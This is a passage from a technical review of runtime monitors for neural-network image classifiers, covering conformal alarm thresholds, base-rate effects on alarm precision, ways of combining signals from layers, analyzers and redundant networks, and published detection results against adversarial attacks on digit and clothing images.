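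Rossolini and colleagues did not publish a calibration test. In their closest experiment, they attacked the clothing test images with the fast gradient sign method at strengths from 0 to 0.35. The average confidence value fell as the attack grew stronger, as it should, but many uncalibrated scores would do the same. By contrast, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty about a runway's position. Its estimates were well calibrated on normal images, though slightly overconfident.

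### Known attacks or safe inputs alone

ROC tuning requires examples of unsafe inputs, and the threshold depends on which ones the engineers have. Rossolini and colleagues saw this when they designed an attack to keep activations inside the stored ranges. Single-Range Coverage detected only 74.9% of digits altered by one version of the attack. After they added 800 examples of the attack to the calibration set, detection rose to 92.5%, but the false alarm rate on safe digits rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

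Tuned thresholds can work on unfamiliar threats. The calibration set contained no out-of-distribution inputs or adversarial patches, yet Single-Range Coverage flagged every one in the tests, probably because they push more neurons out of range than the attacks used for tuning do. It would miss a threat that disturbs fewer neurons.

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of tuning examples matters for other detectors. They tuned the detectors' internal settings, not the final alarm threshold. When separating CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, a detector with three settings had an AUROC of 71.8% if tuned on random noise and 85.7% if tuned on adversarial examples. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector with a single setting hardly changed. Their own method needs no outside examples. It retrains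 the network without some of its classes and uses those classes as the unfamiliar inputs. The three-setting detector reached 86.2% with this method, which required training many extra networks.

Alternatively, engineers can set the alarm threshold τ using safe inputs alone. They decide what false alarm rate they can tolerate, say 1%, and set τ so that only 1% of safe inputs exceed it. They still need unsafe examples to estimate the detection rate, but poorly chosen examples can then distort only that estimate, not the threshold. This seems the better default when designers cannot list the threats in advance.

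### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that adds guarantees to the output of any model. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain the version that limits false alarms. Applied to a coverage analyzer, it would start by counting the deviations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n$ of $n$ safe inputs. A new input with count $\eta$ then gets the p-value

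$$p = \frac{1 + |\{i : \eta_i \ge \eta\}|}{n+1},$$

and the monitor flags it if $p$ is at most α, the tolerated false alarm rate.

Suppose 19 safe inputs have deviation counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 17. For a new input with 12 deviations, only one safe count is at least as high, so $p$ = 2/20 = 0.10. For an input with 18 deviations, $p$ = 1/20 = 0.05. With α = 5%, the monitor accepts the first input and flags the second. It flags exactly the inputs with more than 17 deviations, so setting τ to 17 and rejecting c below 0.5 gives the same decisions. In general, τ is the $k$-th smallest safe count, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

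A new safe input triggers an alarm with a probability of at most α. This guarantee follows from exchangeability, by the same ranking argument as the earlier limit on the average number of deviations. Here, a new safe input scores higher than all 19 others with a probability of at most 1/20. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the analyzer, so even a monitor that assigned random scores would have it, though it would detect only about 5% of unsafe inputs.

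The calibration inputs must be separate from the trusted inputs used to build the signature. Every trusted input lies within the ranges it helped to define, so its count is always 0. Calibrating on the trusted set would give a threshold of 0, and a single deviation would then trigger an alarm.

The number of safe inputs also limits how low α can go. With 450 per class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/451, or 0.22%. A false alarm rate of 0.01% would require 9,999 safe inputs per class, more than even the digit training set could supply.

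Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 450 safe inputs and α = 0.9%, τ is the 447th smallest count, so it depends on a few unusual images. If there are no ties, the true false alarm rate would be between about 0.3% and 1.7% for nine in ten calibration sets of this size. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which chooses the rank so that the error rate stays below the limit with high probability. To keep false alarms below 1% with 95% probability, τ would have to be the highest of the 450 counts.

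The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If a tenth of the driving is at night, an overall rate of 1% could be 0.5% by day and 5.5% at night.

The data may drift from the calibration set during use. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on training data produced 1.94 times the intended false alarm rate on test data. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals as part of maintenance.

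### Conformal monitors for robots and aircraft

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because each closely resembles the one before. Robot researchers avoid this problem by calibrating on whole runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor for robots whose networks turn camera images and instructions into movements. The monitor is calibrated only on successful runs, and α limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. The runs must still be exchangeable with one another, which is doubtful when the robot faces a new task.

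The threshold in that system varies over time because failure scores can differ between phases of a task even when the robot succeeds (*ReAP*, 2026). *ReAP* compares thresholds that depend on elapsed time, relative progress or the stage of the task. A car's analyzer might likewise need different thresholds for motorways and car parks.

Conformal methods can limit missed detections instead, if engineers calibrate them on unsafe examples. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, simulated a test manoeuvre with uncertain aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe flights. Their monitor has to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration becomes excessive. Over ten such calibration sets, each tested on 500 flights, the average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. With 50 examples, the method cannot guarantee a miss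 rate below 1/51, or about 2%, unless it always raises an alarm. The guarantee also holds only if real unsafe flights resemble the simulated ones. Engineers cannot collect a comparable sample of attacks if the attacker can invent a new method.

Another variant, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts its limits during operation. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict collisions of small race cars, and reports that it kept its guarantees on unfamiliar data where other methods failed. This adjustment normally requires feedback on whether earlier predictions were right. A collision monitor gets that feedback within seconds, but an image classifier in a car may never receive the true class.

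None of these monitors counts out-of-range neurons, but the calibration step would work the same way for a coverage analyzer, since calibration needs only a score for each input or run.

### How many alarms are real

In the digit tests, Single-Range Coverage detected 97.1% of adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack and had a false alarm rate of 0.9%. If it kept those rates in a system where one input in 10,000 is unsafe, it would flag about 97 of the 100 unsafe inputs in a million. It would also flag about 8,999 of the 999,900 safe inputs, so only 97 of 9,096 alarms, or 1.1%, would be real.

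In general, if a share π of inputs is unsafe, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{DR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{DR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FAR}},$$

where DR is the detection rate and FAR the false alarm rate. It depends heavily on π:

| Unsafe inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |

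The top row corresponds to test sets with as many unsafe inputs as safe ones. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues that the detection and false alarm rates carry over to a new setting, but the share of alarms that are correct does not. The rates themselves carry over only if the new safe and unsafe inputs resemble the old ones. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that the base rate can change which detector of AI-generated images is the better choice. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of a single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

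In the 1-in-10,000 case, an alarm still raises the chance that the input is unsafe from 0.01% to 1.1%, and an acceptance lowers it to about 1 in 340,000. Whether a 1.1% chance justifies a reaction depends on how disruptive or dangerous the reaction is. Slowing down slightly might be worthwhile, but an emergency stop on a motorway probably would not be.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, about 1/90 of the measured rate. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would require about 31,000 independent safe inputs with no false alarms, but the digit experiment had only 4,500 safe images left for evaluation.

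Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which directly controls the share of alarms that are false. It ranks the p-values of a batch of inputs and applies a stricter limit when few of them look anomalous. In their test on space shuttle data, with a target of 20%, 18% of the alarms were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. Rare events require much more calibration data. Flagging a single unsafe frame among 1,800 with a target of 10% requires a p-value of at most 0.1/1,800, which is possible only with about 18,000 safe calibration inputs. The procedure also can't be run until the whole batch is available, and the versions that decide on each input immediately apply stricter limits.

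### From frames to alarms per minute

A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 1,800 frames a minute, so a false alarm rate of 0.9% means about 16 false alarms a minute. If one frame in 10,000 is unsafe, an unsafe frame appears every five and a half minutes on average. The same α can be strict or lax depending on how often the monitor makes a decision. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses α = 0.1% for sensor readings taken every ten seconds, and reports an expected rate of roughly one false alarm every three hours. At 30 frames per second, the same α would produce one every 33 seconds.

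These averages do not depend on whether frames are correlated, but the pattern of alarms does. If frames were independent, the 16 false alarms would be scattered through the minute, and a minute without any would be almost impossible. In real video, an unusual but harmless view, such as low sun on a wet road, can trigger alarms for as long as it lasts. If false alarms came in one-second episodes of 30 frames, an episode would occur about every two minutes. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove isolated false alarms but not these longer episodes.

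Correlation also reduces the value of calibration data. At 30 frames per second, 4,500 consecutive frames cover only two and a half minutes of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of weather. A threshold based on them could fail when the weather changes, so engineers need to take safe frames from many separate journeys.

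## Combining signals from layers, analyzers and networks

A coverage analyzer combines thousands of signals before anyone sets a threshold, because every monitored neuron can add to the cost η. Engineers can also run several analyzers on one network, or several networks on the same image. An extra signal may catch unsafe inputs that the others miss, but it also adds false alarms. How much it helps depends largely on whether the signals fail on the same inputs.

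### Layers within one analyzer

Rossolini and colleagues add up the cost over all monitored neurons and put the total into a single exponential. Exponentials turn sums into products, so the result is the same as if every layer had its own confidence value and the analyzer multiplied them:

$$c = 2^{-(\eta_1+\eta_2+\eta_3)/\tau} = 2^{-\eta_1/\tau}\cdot 2^{-\eta_2/\tau}\cdot 2^{-\eta_3/\tau}.$$

With τ = 10 and counts of 2, 1 and 0 in the three layers, the layer values are 0.87, 0.93 and 1, and their product is 0.81. Multiplication suits the probabilities of independent events, but neighbouring neurons are far from independent because they process overlapping patches of the same image.

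Dependence leaves the average count unchanged but can greatly increase its spread. If each of $N$ neurons is out of range with probability $p$, and ρ is the average correlation between two neurons' deviations, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\eta) = N p (1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

For the digit classifier, the earlier limit of 5.1 deviations per safe image corresponds to $p$ = 2/5,931 for each of 15,220 neurons. If the neurons were independent, the standard deviation of the count per image would be 2.3, and counts above 15 would be very rare. An average correlation of just 0.01 between neurons would raise the standard deviation to 28, which is possible only if a few safe images have very many deviations.

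Large layers also dominate the total because every deviation counts equally. Sixty-three deviating neurons are 0.5% of the first layer but would be 12.6% of the last hidden layer. Averaging the layers' shares of deviating neurons, much as Neuron Activation Coverage averages its scores, would give each layer equal weight.

k-Nearest Neighbours Coverage already does this, because each layer contributes at most 75 of the 225 possible agreeing neighbours. Its sum can still hide a warning. Counts of 75, 75 and 0 give the same total as 50, 50 and 50, although in the first case every neighbour in the last hidden layer belongs to a different class from the one the network predicted.

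One remedy is to convert each layer's count into a p-value, using the conformal method from the previous section. The analyzer then flags an input if any of the three p-values is at most α/3. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below α no matter how strongly the layers are correlated, but a low α requires more data than it would with a single count. With 450 safe inputs per class, α cannot go below 0.67%, compared with 0.22% for a single count.

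Adding a layer can also make detection worse. Rossolini and colleagues tested different combinations of layers and noted that detection sometimes improved when they monitored fewer. For example, suppose safe and unsafe inputs average 2 and 12 deviations in one layer, with a standard deviation of 3, while a second layer averages 20 for both, with a standard deviation of 10. If the two layers vary independently, summing their deviations leaves the gap between the averages at 10 but raises the standard deviation to 10.4, so the gap shrinks from 3.3 standard deviations to just under one.

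*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) combines signals from several layers to address adversarial attacks and ordinary misclassifications as well as unfamiliar inputs.

### Several analyzers on one network

On the clothing images, Single-Range Coverage did better than nearest neighbours against some attacks and worse against others. Rossolini and colleagues therefore suggested running several methods in parallel, but did not test this. The results for each method alone still limit what a combination could achieve. The table covers the Carlini-Wagner attack and a strong version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method.

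| Rule | Carlini-Wagner detected | PGD detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Range alone | 81.3% | 97.9% | 11.0% |
| Nearest neighbours alone | 90.7% | 85.9% | 7.9% |
| Flag if either does | 90.7–100% | 97.9–100% | 11.0–18.9% |
| Flag only if both do | 72.0–81.3% | 83.8–85.9% | 0–7.9% |

The ranges cover every possible degree of overlap between the two methods. If their errors were independent, flagging an image when either method raises an alarm would detect 98.3% of the Carlini-Wagner examples but reject 18.0% of safe images. That false alarm rate is high, although engineers could lower it by recalibrating both thresholds and accepting a lower detection rate.

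There is little reason to add a second analyzer for the digits. Single-Range Coverage alone detected at least 96.8% of every type of unsafe input in the main test, with false alarms on 0.9% of safe images, compared with 4.5% for nearest neighbours. Flagging an image when either analyzer raises an alarm would therefore increase false alarms at least fivefold and improve detection of any type of unsafe input by at most 3.2 percentage points.

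Confidence values are harder to merge than alarms, because the same value means different things under different methods. Converting the values to p-values first would put them on the same scale.

Running analyzers in parallel also adds their overheads together. The system could instead run Single-Range Coverage on every image and the nearest-neighbour search only when the first result is close to the threshold. The measured overheads are 22.9% for Single-Range Coverage and 255% for the search, so if one image in ten needed the search, the average overhead would be about 48%. But a control system must reserve time for the worst case, in which both run and the overhead is still 278%, so this approach mostly saves energy.

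Signals can be combined without access to a network's activations. SPROUT, a 2023 safety wrapper by Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, combines several uncertainty measures for a classifier whose internals are hidden. Such measures can overlap heavily. For example, the top softmax score and the entropy of the scores are computed from the same few numbers, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

### Joining two methods in one monitor

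Engineers can build one monitor from parts of two instead of running both. In 2024 Hashemi and colleagues combined their Gaussian monitor, which resists outliers but treats each neuron separately, with the clustered boxes of Henzinger and colleagues. Their software clusters the activations of correctly classified inputs in each class and builds a Gaussian monitor for each cluster. At run time, it finds the clusters whose centres are closest to the new activations, and the neurons vote as in the original Gaussian monitor.

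Hashemi and colleagues set the thresholds so that 10% of correctly classified images caused a false alarm. They then measured how many misclassified images from the same datasets the monitors detected:

| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, last hidden layer | 5.2% | 21.7% |
| Gaussian, second-to-last hidden layer | 10.8% | 41.1% |
| Joined monitor, last hidden layer | 21.7% | 49.9% |

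A monitor that flagged images at random would detect 10% of the errors at this false alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, the plain Gaussian monitor was roughly as good as chance in one layer and worse than chance in the other. The joined monitor detected about twice as many errors as chance would, but still missed almost four in five.

Clustering did not help every method. A multivariate Gaussian, which also stores how the neurons vary together, detected 24.2% of the CIFAR-10 errors without clusters, more than the joined monitor did, but 20.1% with two clusters and 16.2% with three. A plausible reason is that the covariance matrix already captures much of what the clusters would add, while splitting the images into clusters leaves fewer for estimating each cluster's matrix.

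The same experiments suggest that most of the neurons' votes were largely redundant. When the joined monitor used only the quarter of neurons with the most influence on the class output, it still detected 19.6% of the errors, compared with 21.7% when it used all of them. Hashemi and colleagues left combining several layers to future work.

### Several networks and a vote

Safety engineers have long built critical components in several different versions and compared their outputs. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* (2019), proposed doing this with learned controllers. Several networks with different designs, different training data or both run side by side on the same inputs and produce the same kind of output. A step called "voting and consolidation" then turns the outputs into one command, but Biondi and colleagues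 give no rule for this step.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested a later design from the same laboratory on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. The design has one learned controller and no voting. They left monitoring the network's own behaviour to future work.

A natural extension is to give each redundant network its own coverage analyzer. Each analyzer would need a separate signature, because a signature describes the neurons of one network. Running three networks with Single-Range Coverage one after another would take about 3.7 times as long as running one network without it. Neither Biondi and colleagues in 2019 nor Rossolini and colleagues specify how to combine the resulting confidence values, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions.

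Suppose two networks classify a road sign as "stop", with confidence values of 0.87 and 0.60, and a third classifies it as "speed limit", with 0.05. A plain majority vote gives "stop" and ignores the confidence values. Other rules give these results:

| Rule | Only the two "stop" networks | All three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.735 | 0.507 |
| Product | 0.522 | 0.026 |
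| Share of total confidence behind "stop" | 1 | 0.967 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, all four rules accept "stop" if they use only the networks that voted for it. If they use all three networks, the minimum and the product reject it, and the mean barely accepts it.

The designer has to decide whether the third network's confidence of 0.05 in "speed limit" is a reason to disregard only that network's vote or to doubt all three. The image pushed the third network's count to 4.3 times its threshold, and all three networks received the same image. If a sticker or glare on the sign caused the high count, the other two answers are suspect as well, but a fault in the third network would be no reason to doubt them. The confidence values over time could help to distinguish the two causes. A faulty network would probably have low confidence on frame after frame, whereas a strange sign would affect only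 the frames in which it appears.

### What each rule assumes

Taking the minimum treats a decision as only as trustworthy as the least familiar response behind it. This method doesn't require the signals to be independent, but it becomes stricter with every added network because each one could produce a low value. Ten networks therefore need a different cut-off from three, and the size of the difference can only be determined by calibration.

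When confidence values are averaged across networks, high confidence in one network offsets low confidence in another. Values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 average 0.65, so two confident networks can hide a serious warning from the third. Averaging also requires the values to be comparable, but each depends on thresholds that engineers tuned separately.

The product treats the values as independent probabilities and estimates the chance that every network is right. This standard is demanding and penalises redundancy, since three values of 0.9 give 0.73 and ten give 0.35. For Single-Range Coverage, multiplying confidence values is the same as dividing each count by its threshold and adding the results. The counts for the two "stop" networks are 0.20 and 0.74 of their thresholds, which add up to 0.94 and give a combined confidence value of 0.522. Using the geometric mean instead gives 0.72 and removes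 the dependence on the number of networks.

The confidence-weighted vote assumes that networks with higher values should have more influence. This is sensible for choosing between answers, but the result measures agreement rather than trust. If the two "stop" networks had values of 0.10 and 0.05 and the third had 0.01, "stop" would still win with 94% of the total, even though every analyzer had rejected its network's output. Dividing the support for "stop" by the number of networks avoids this problem, giving 0.49 in the original example and 0.05 in this one.

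It is tempting to apply probability theory directly. Suppose the sign must be one of the two types, both equally likely beforehand, and the confidence values are independent probabilities of being right. The odds in favour of "stop" are then

$$\frac{0.87}{0.13}\times\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 191,$$

or 99.5%. The third network contributes the largest factor, because a network that is right only 5% of the time is strong evidence against whatever it predicts. This is absurd for a coverage analyzer, whose confidence values are not probabilities.

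Weights can also come from past performance. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) weighted each voter by one minus the share of inputs it had answered wrongly. For the paper's three image classifiers, the published error rates imply weights of about 0.82, 0.94 and 0.94. Any two of these outweigh the third, so when all three give an answer, the weighted vote picks the same winner as a simple majority.

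Many controllers output a number instead of a class, so it matters whether the networks' outputs are combined by mean or median. If three networks output steering angles of 2°, 3° and 40°, the mean is 15° and the median is 3°. The mean can be dangerous even when no network is wrong. If one network steers 10° left around an obstacle and another steers 10° right, the mean steers straight into it.

### More detection or fewer false alarms

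Three independent monitors that each miss 5% of unsafe inputs would all miss the same input only 0.0125% of the time, since 0.05³ = 0.000125. If each also has a false alarm rate of 5%, however, flagging on any alarm rejects 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of safe inputs. Requiring two alarms is a compromise that improves on a single monitor in both respects:

| Rule for three monitors | Missed, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed, mostly shared | False alarms, mostly shared |
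|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| At least two alarms | 0.73% | 0.73% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| All three alarms | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

The last two columns assume that four percentage points of each monitor's 5% failure rate come from inputs on which all three fail together, and that the remaining failures are independent. Under that assumption, the "any alarm" rule misses 320 times as many unsafe inputs as it would if all failures were independent, and three monitors are only slightly better than one.

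The "all three alarms" row also describes recovery blocks, another design that Khokhar and colleagues tested. The system tries one classifier after another and accepts the first answer that passes its check. Each extra attempt raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer as well as the chance of finding a usable one. When their image system ended with a classifier that rarely rejected anything, the sequence behaved much like an ordinary network, with few rejections and many errors.

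### How often networks fail together

Khokhar and colleagues found that about four fifths of all failures were shared. They studied fail-controlled classifiers, which pair a classifier with a check that can withhold the classifier's answer. In the image tests, a score check rejected answers with a softmax score below 0.8, and a safety wrapper combined this check with a second network that examined the input. The datasets contained flowers, facial expressions and food, and a fifth of the test images were deliberately unfamiliar, for example because of rotation, noise or an adversarial attack.

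The next table shows the share of all inputs on which two such systems both accepted a wrong answer. The last column is the product of their separate error rates.

| Pair of systems | Errors of each | Both wrong, measured | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet with score check, VGG with wrapper | 5.1%, 7.0% | 4% | 0.36% |
| Inception with score check, AlexNet with wrapper | 6.5%, 5.6% | 4% | 0.36% |
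| Inception with score check, Inception with wrapper | 6.5%, 6.4% | 6% | 0.42% |

When the DenseNet system accepted a wrong answer, the VGG system also accepted a wrong answer in roughly 78% of cases. Two systems built on the same Inception network shared nearly all their errors, so adding a second check to a copy of a network provided almost no diversity. Some of the shared errors may be less harmful than they appear, because two systems can give different wrong answers, and a vote would expose the disagreement.

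These rates are averages over the three datasets, so they could exaggerate the dependence if one dataset was much harder than the others. But even if every error had occurred in a single dataset, independence within it would give a joint rate of at most 1.1% for the DenseNet and VGG systems, well below the measured 4%.

The DenseNet system rejected 32.7% of all inputs and the VGG system 33.6%. These rejections also overlapped, with both systems rejecting 25% of inputs, compared with 11% if they had been independent. An "any alarm" rule, which rejects an input whenever either system does, would therefore reject 41% of inputs instead of 55%. The overlap reduces both the rule's false alarms and its extra detection.

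Shared training is one likely cause. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet and then learned from the same images, so any gap in those images affected every network. An intrinsically ambiguous photograph would also mislead several networks at once, even if they were trained differently. These results cannot separate the two causes.

A test on MetroPT, a set of readings from a metro control system, gives clearer evidence about training data. Khokhar and colleagues removed all examples of an oil leak from the training data, and unfamiliar readings made up 12% of the test data. A decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost then each misclassified 12.6% of the readings, and their confidence scores almost never fell below 0.8. All three very probably took the unseen leak for normal operation, so a vote between them would have confirmed the mistake.

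A component with a different task, an input checker that rejected anomalous readings before classification, did much better. It cut the random forest's accepted errors from 12.6% to almost zero by rejecting 12.6% of the readings, nearly all of which would have been misclassified. The same arrangement worked less well on network-intrusion data, where it cut accepted errors from 12.3% to 2.6% but rejected 22.2% of inputs, more than half of them unnecessarily.

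Voting still left fewer wrong answers than the other designs overall, partly because it rejected many inputs. But it did not reliably detect unfamiliar images. In a test on those images alone, it rejected 90% of the facial expressions, 37% of the flowers and 25% of the food. Some of the accepted images may have received the right label despite the alteration.

Weighted voting apparently did better, rejecting between 80% and 100%, but the figures are hard to trust. One of the methods combined in that vote reportedly rejected 3.2% of all images and at least 83% of the unfamiliar ones. If a fifth of the images were unfamiliar, rejecting 83% of those would mean rejecting at least 16.6% of all images, not 3.2%.

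Khokhar and colleagues also tried stacking, in which another classifier learns to combine the outputs and confidence values. On data with two classes, normal and anomalous, stacking produced more correct answers because the extra classifier could learn that a rejection usually meant an anomaly. That shortcut does not work with many classes, and on the images stacking left more errors than voting.

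### Designing for shared failures

Different training data and network designs remove some common causes of failure, but a dirty camera lens can still affect every network that uses that camera. Adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network often fools another. Biondi and colleagues also sought diversity beyond the vote. In their architecture, several safety components each look for a different class of fault, and any one of them can trigger a switch to the safe controller. They describe these components as "conceived to be uncorrelated", which describes a design goal rather than a measured result.

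Engineers can control false alarms without assuming that the signals are independent by merging them into one score, such as the lowest confidence value from three networks, and setting a conformal threshold for that score. The guarantee on false alarms then holds even if the three networks are identical.

The detection rate has no such guarantee, so engineers have to measure it by running every network and analyzer on the same unsafe inputs and counting how often they all miss. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.0125% would take about 24,000 independent unsafe inputs with no joint misses, and the result would apply only to the kinds of unsafe input tested.

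## How many unsafe inputs the analyzers detected in tests

In 2021 tests on digit images, Single-Range Coverage flagged 96.8% to 100% of unsafe inputs, depending on the type of input, and accepted 99.1% of safe ones. On clothing images, it flagged 81.3% to 100% of unsafe inputs and accepted 89% of safe ones. Some of the 100% results came from artificial images that were probably easy for this method to detect. Later tests of related methods on driving scenes and natural photographs gave more mixed results.

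### The digit and clothing tests

Rossolini and colleagues used the small LeNet-type networks described earlier. One correctly classified 99.1% of the MNIST test digits, and the other 91.1% of the F-MNIST clothing images. The researchers say they worked at this small scale because this research was at an early stage and the closest earlier studies used networks and datasets of similar complexity.

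The tests used four attacks on the networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and the basic iterative method (BIM) take many smaller steps and recalculate the best direction after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The first three attacks each had a weak and a strong version, which differed in how far a pixel could change.

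The researchers also tested two types of unsafe input that they had not used to set the thresholds. Adversarial patches change only a square of 8 × 8 pixels. To make the "out-of-distribution" inputs, the researchers altered training images until the network assigned them to a chosen class with a softmax score of at least 0.99. They included adversarial examples and patches in the test only if the network misclassified them with a score above 0.8.

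In the table, the first number in each pair is for digits and the second for clothing. All but the second column are percentages.

| Input | Number tested | Single-Range | Multi-Range, Q = 32 | Nearest neighbours | VisionGuard | Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, weak | 500 / 3,400 | 99.8 / 85.5 | 97.6 / 84.8 | 95.8 / 91.5 | 98.6 / 88.0 | 97.6 / 88.1 |
| FGSM, strong | 3,200 / 1,400 | 100 / 92.9 | 99.4 / 95.2 | 94.1 / 88.3 | 93.0 / 78.5 | 93.6 / 81.4 |
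| PGD, weak | 1,800 / 3,400 | 98.9 / 85.2 | 96.8 / 84.1 | 97.0 / 93.5 | 98.9 / 90.1 | 97.6 / 97.3 |
| PGD, strong | 3,200 / 3,400 | 100 / 97.9 | 91.9 / 94.2 | 95.5 / 85.9 | 81.0 / 17.5 | 88.2 / 32.5 |
| BIM, weak | 500 / 1,500 | 96.8 / 84.2 | 94.3 / 84.8 | 96.4 / 91.6 | 100 / 99.7 | 98.5 / 100 |
| BIM, strong | 3,200 / 3,400 | 99.5 / 98.6 | 86.1 / 92.4 | 95.2 / 83.1 | 84.3 / 16.1 | 87.0 / 23.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 500 / 300 | 97.1 / 81.3 | 95.9 / 82.9 | 96.0 / 90.7 | 100 / 99.3 | 98.9 / 100 |
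| Out-of-distribution | 4,000 / 4,000 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 34.6 / 84.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Patch | 100 / 1,000 | 100 / 100 | 89.1 / 91.1 | 99.5 / 95.1 | 95.7 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 |
| Safe inputs accepted | 4,500 / about 4,500 | 99.1 / 89.0 | 95.1 / 89.2 | 95.5 / 92.1 | 92.5 / 67.1 | 93.8 / 73.2 |

Some of the published sample sizes must be approximate. For example, a detection rate of 99.5% is impossible with exactly 100 patches, because each one counts for a whole percentage point. The number of safe clothing images is also doubtful. The paper gives 9,000 safe test images, half of them for setting thresholds, without distinguishing between the datasets. For clothing, 9,000 would be 90% of the test images, but only 87.8% of the training images passed the same filter.

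### Which coverage method did best

Single-Range Coverage was the best of the coverage methods on every type of unsafe digit and had the fewest false alarms. No method was clearly best on clothing. Averaged over the seven attack settings, Single-Range Coverage and nearest neighbours both detected about 89% of adversarial examples, but nearest neighbours had fewer false alarms (7.9%, against 11%).

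Single-Range Coverage detected the strong PGD and BIM attacks on clothing images better than the weak ones, presumably because larger pixel changes push more neurons out of range. Nearest neighbours did better on the weak attacks than on the strong ones.

Attack strength also explains part of the gap between digits and clothing. The weak attacks on clothing changed each pixel by at most 0.015 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 to 0.1 for digits. In one case, PGD ran with identical settings on both datasets, with a limit of 0.1, and Single-Range Coverage detected 98.9% of the digits and 97.9% of the clothing. But when FGSM ran at the same strength on both, the gap was wider, at 99.8% and 92.9%. Weaker attacks also cannot explain why Single-Range Coverage rejected a twelve times larger share of safe clothing images than of safe digits.

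Multi-Range Coverage stores far more information than Single-Range Coverage but did worse on digits. With 32 sub-ranges it detected an average of 94.6% of adversarial digits, against 98.9% for single ranges. With 16 sub-ranges the average was 91.3%, and the false alarm rate rose to 8.1%. This fits the earlier calculation that ordinary activations build up a large penalty under this method. It also did worse on patches, where the version with 32 sub-ranges missed about a tenth and single ranges missed none.

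Nearest neighbours flagged only 34.6% of the out-of-distribution digits. This is well above the 4.5% that a random detector with the same false alarm rate would have caught, although Rossolini and colleagues call it close to coin tossing. Accepting almost two thirds of these images is still a serious failure for a method meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The likely cause is that the analyzer ignores how far away the neighbours are.

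### Detectors that alter the image

VisionGuard and Feature Squeezing, which check whether the network's answer changes when the image is simplified, performed very well against the weakest attacks. On clothing images, they detected at least 99.3% of the Carlini-Wagner and weak BIM examples, while Single-Range Coverage detected 81.3% and 84.2%, respectively.

Both detectors did much worse against strong attacks. A weak attack stops soon after the image crosses into the wrong class, so a little smoothing can bring it back, but a strong attack pushes the image far enough in that the wrong answer survives smoothing. VisionGuard flagged 32.9% of safe clothing images but only 17.5% of strong PGD examples, so an alarm was evidence against an attack of this kind. Neither detector flagged any out-of-distribution inputs. Those images had scores of at least 0.99, and simplifying them evidently did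 not change the scores enough.

All the methods used the same images for setting thresholds. However, the coverage methods had a separate threshold for each of the ten classes, while VisionGuard and Feature Squeezing had only one threshold each for all classes. This may have given the coverage methods an advantage.

VisionGuard has also been tested on a wider range of data than the coverage methods, which Rossolini and colleagues tested only on digits and clothing. *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (2021) reports that VisionGuard outperformed existing defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of physically altered traffic signs. The evaluation also included data from a moving vehicle.

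### How demanding the tests were

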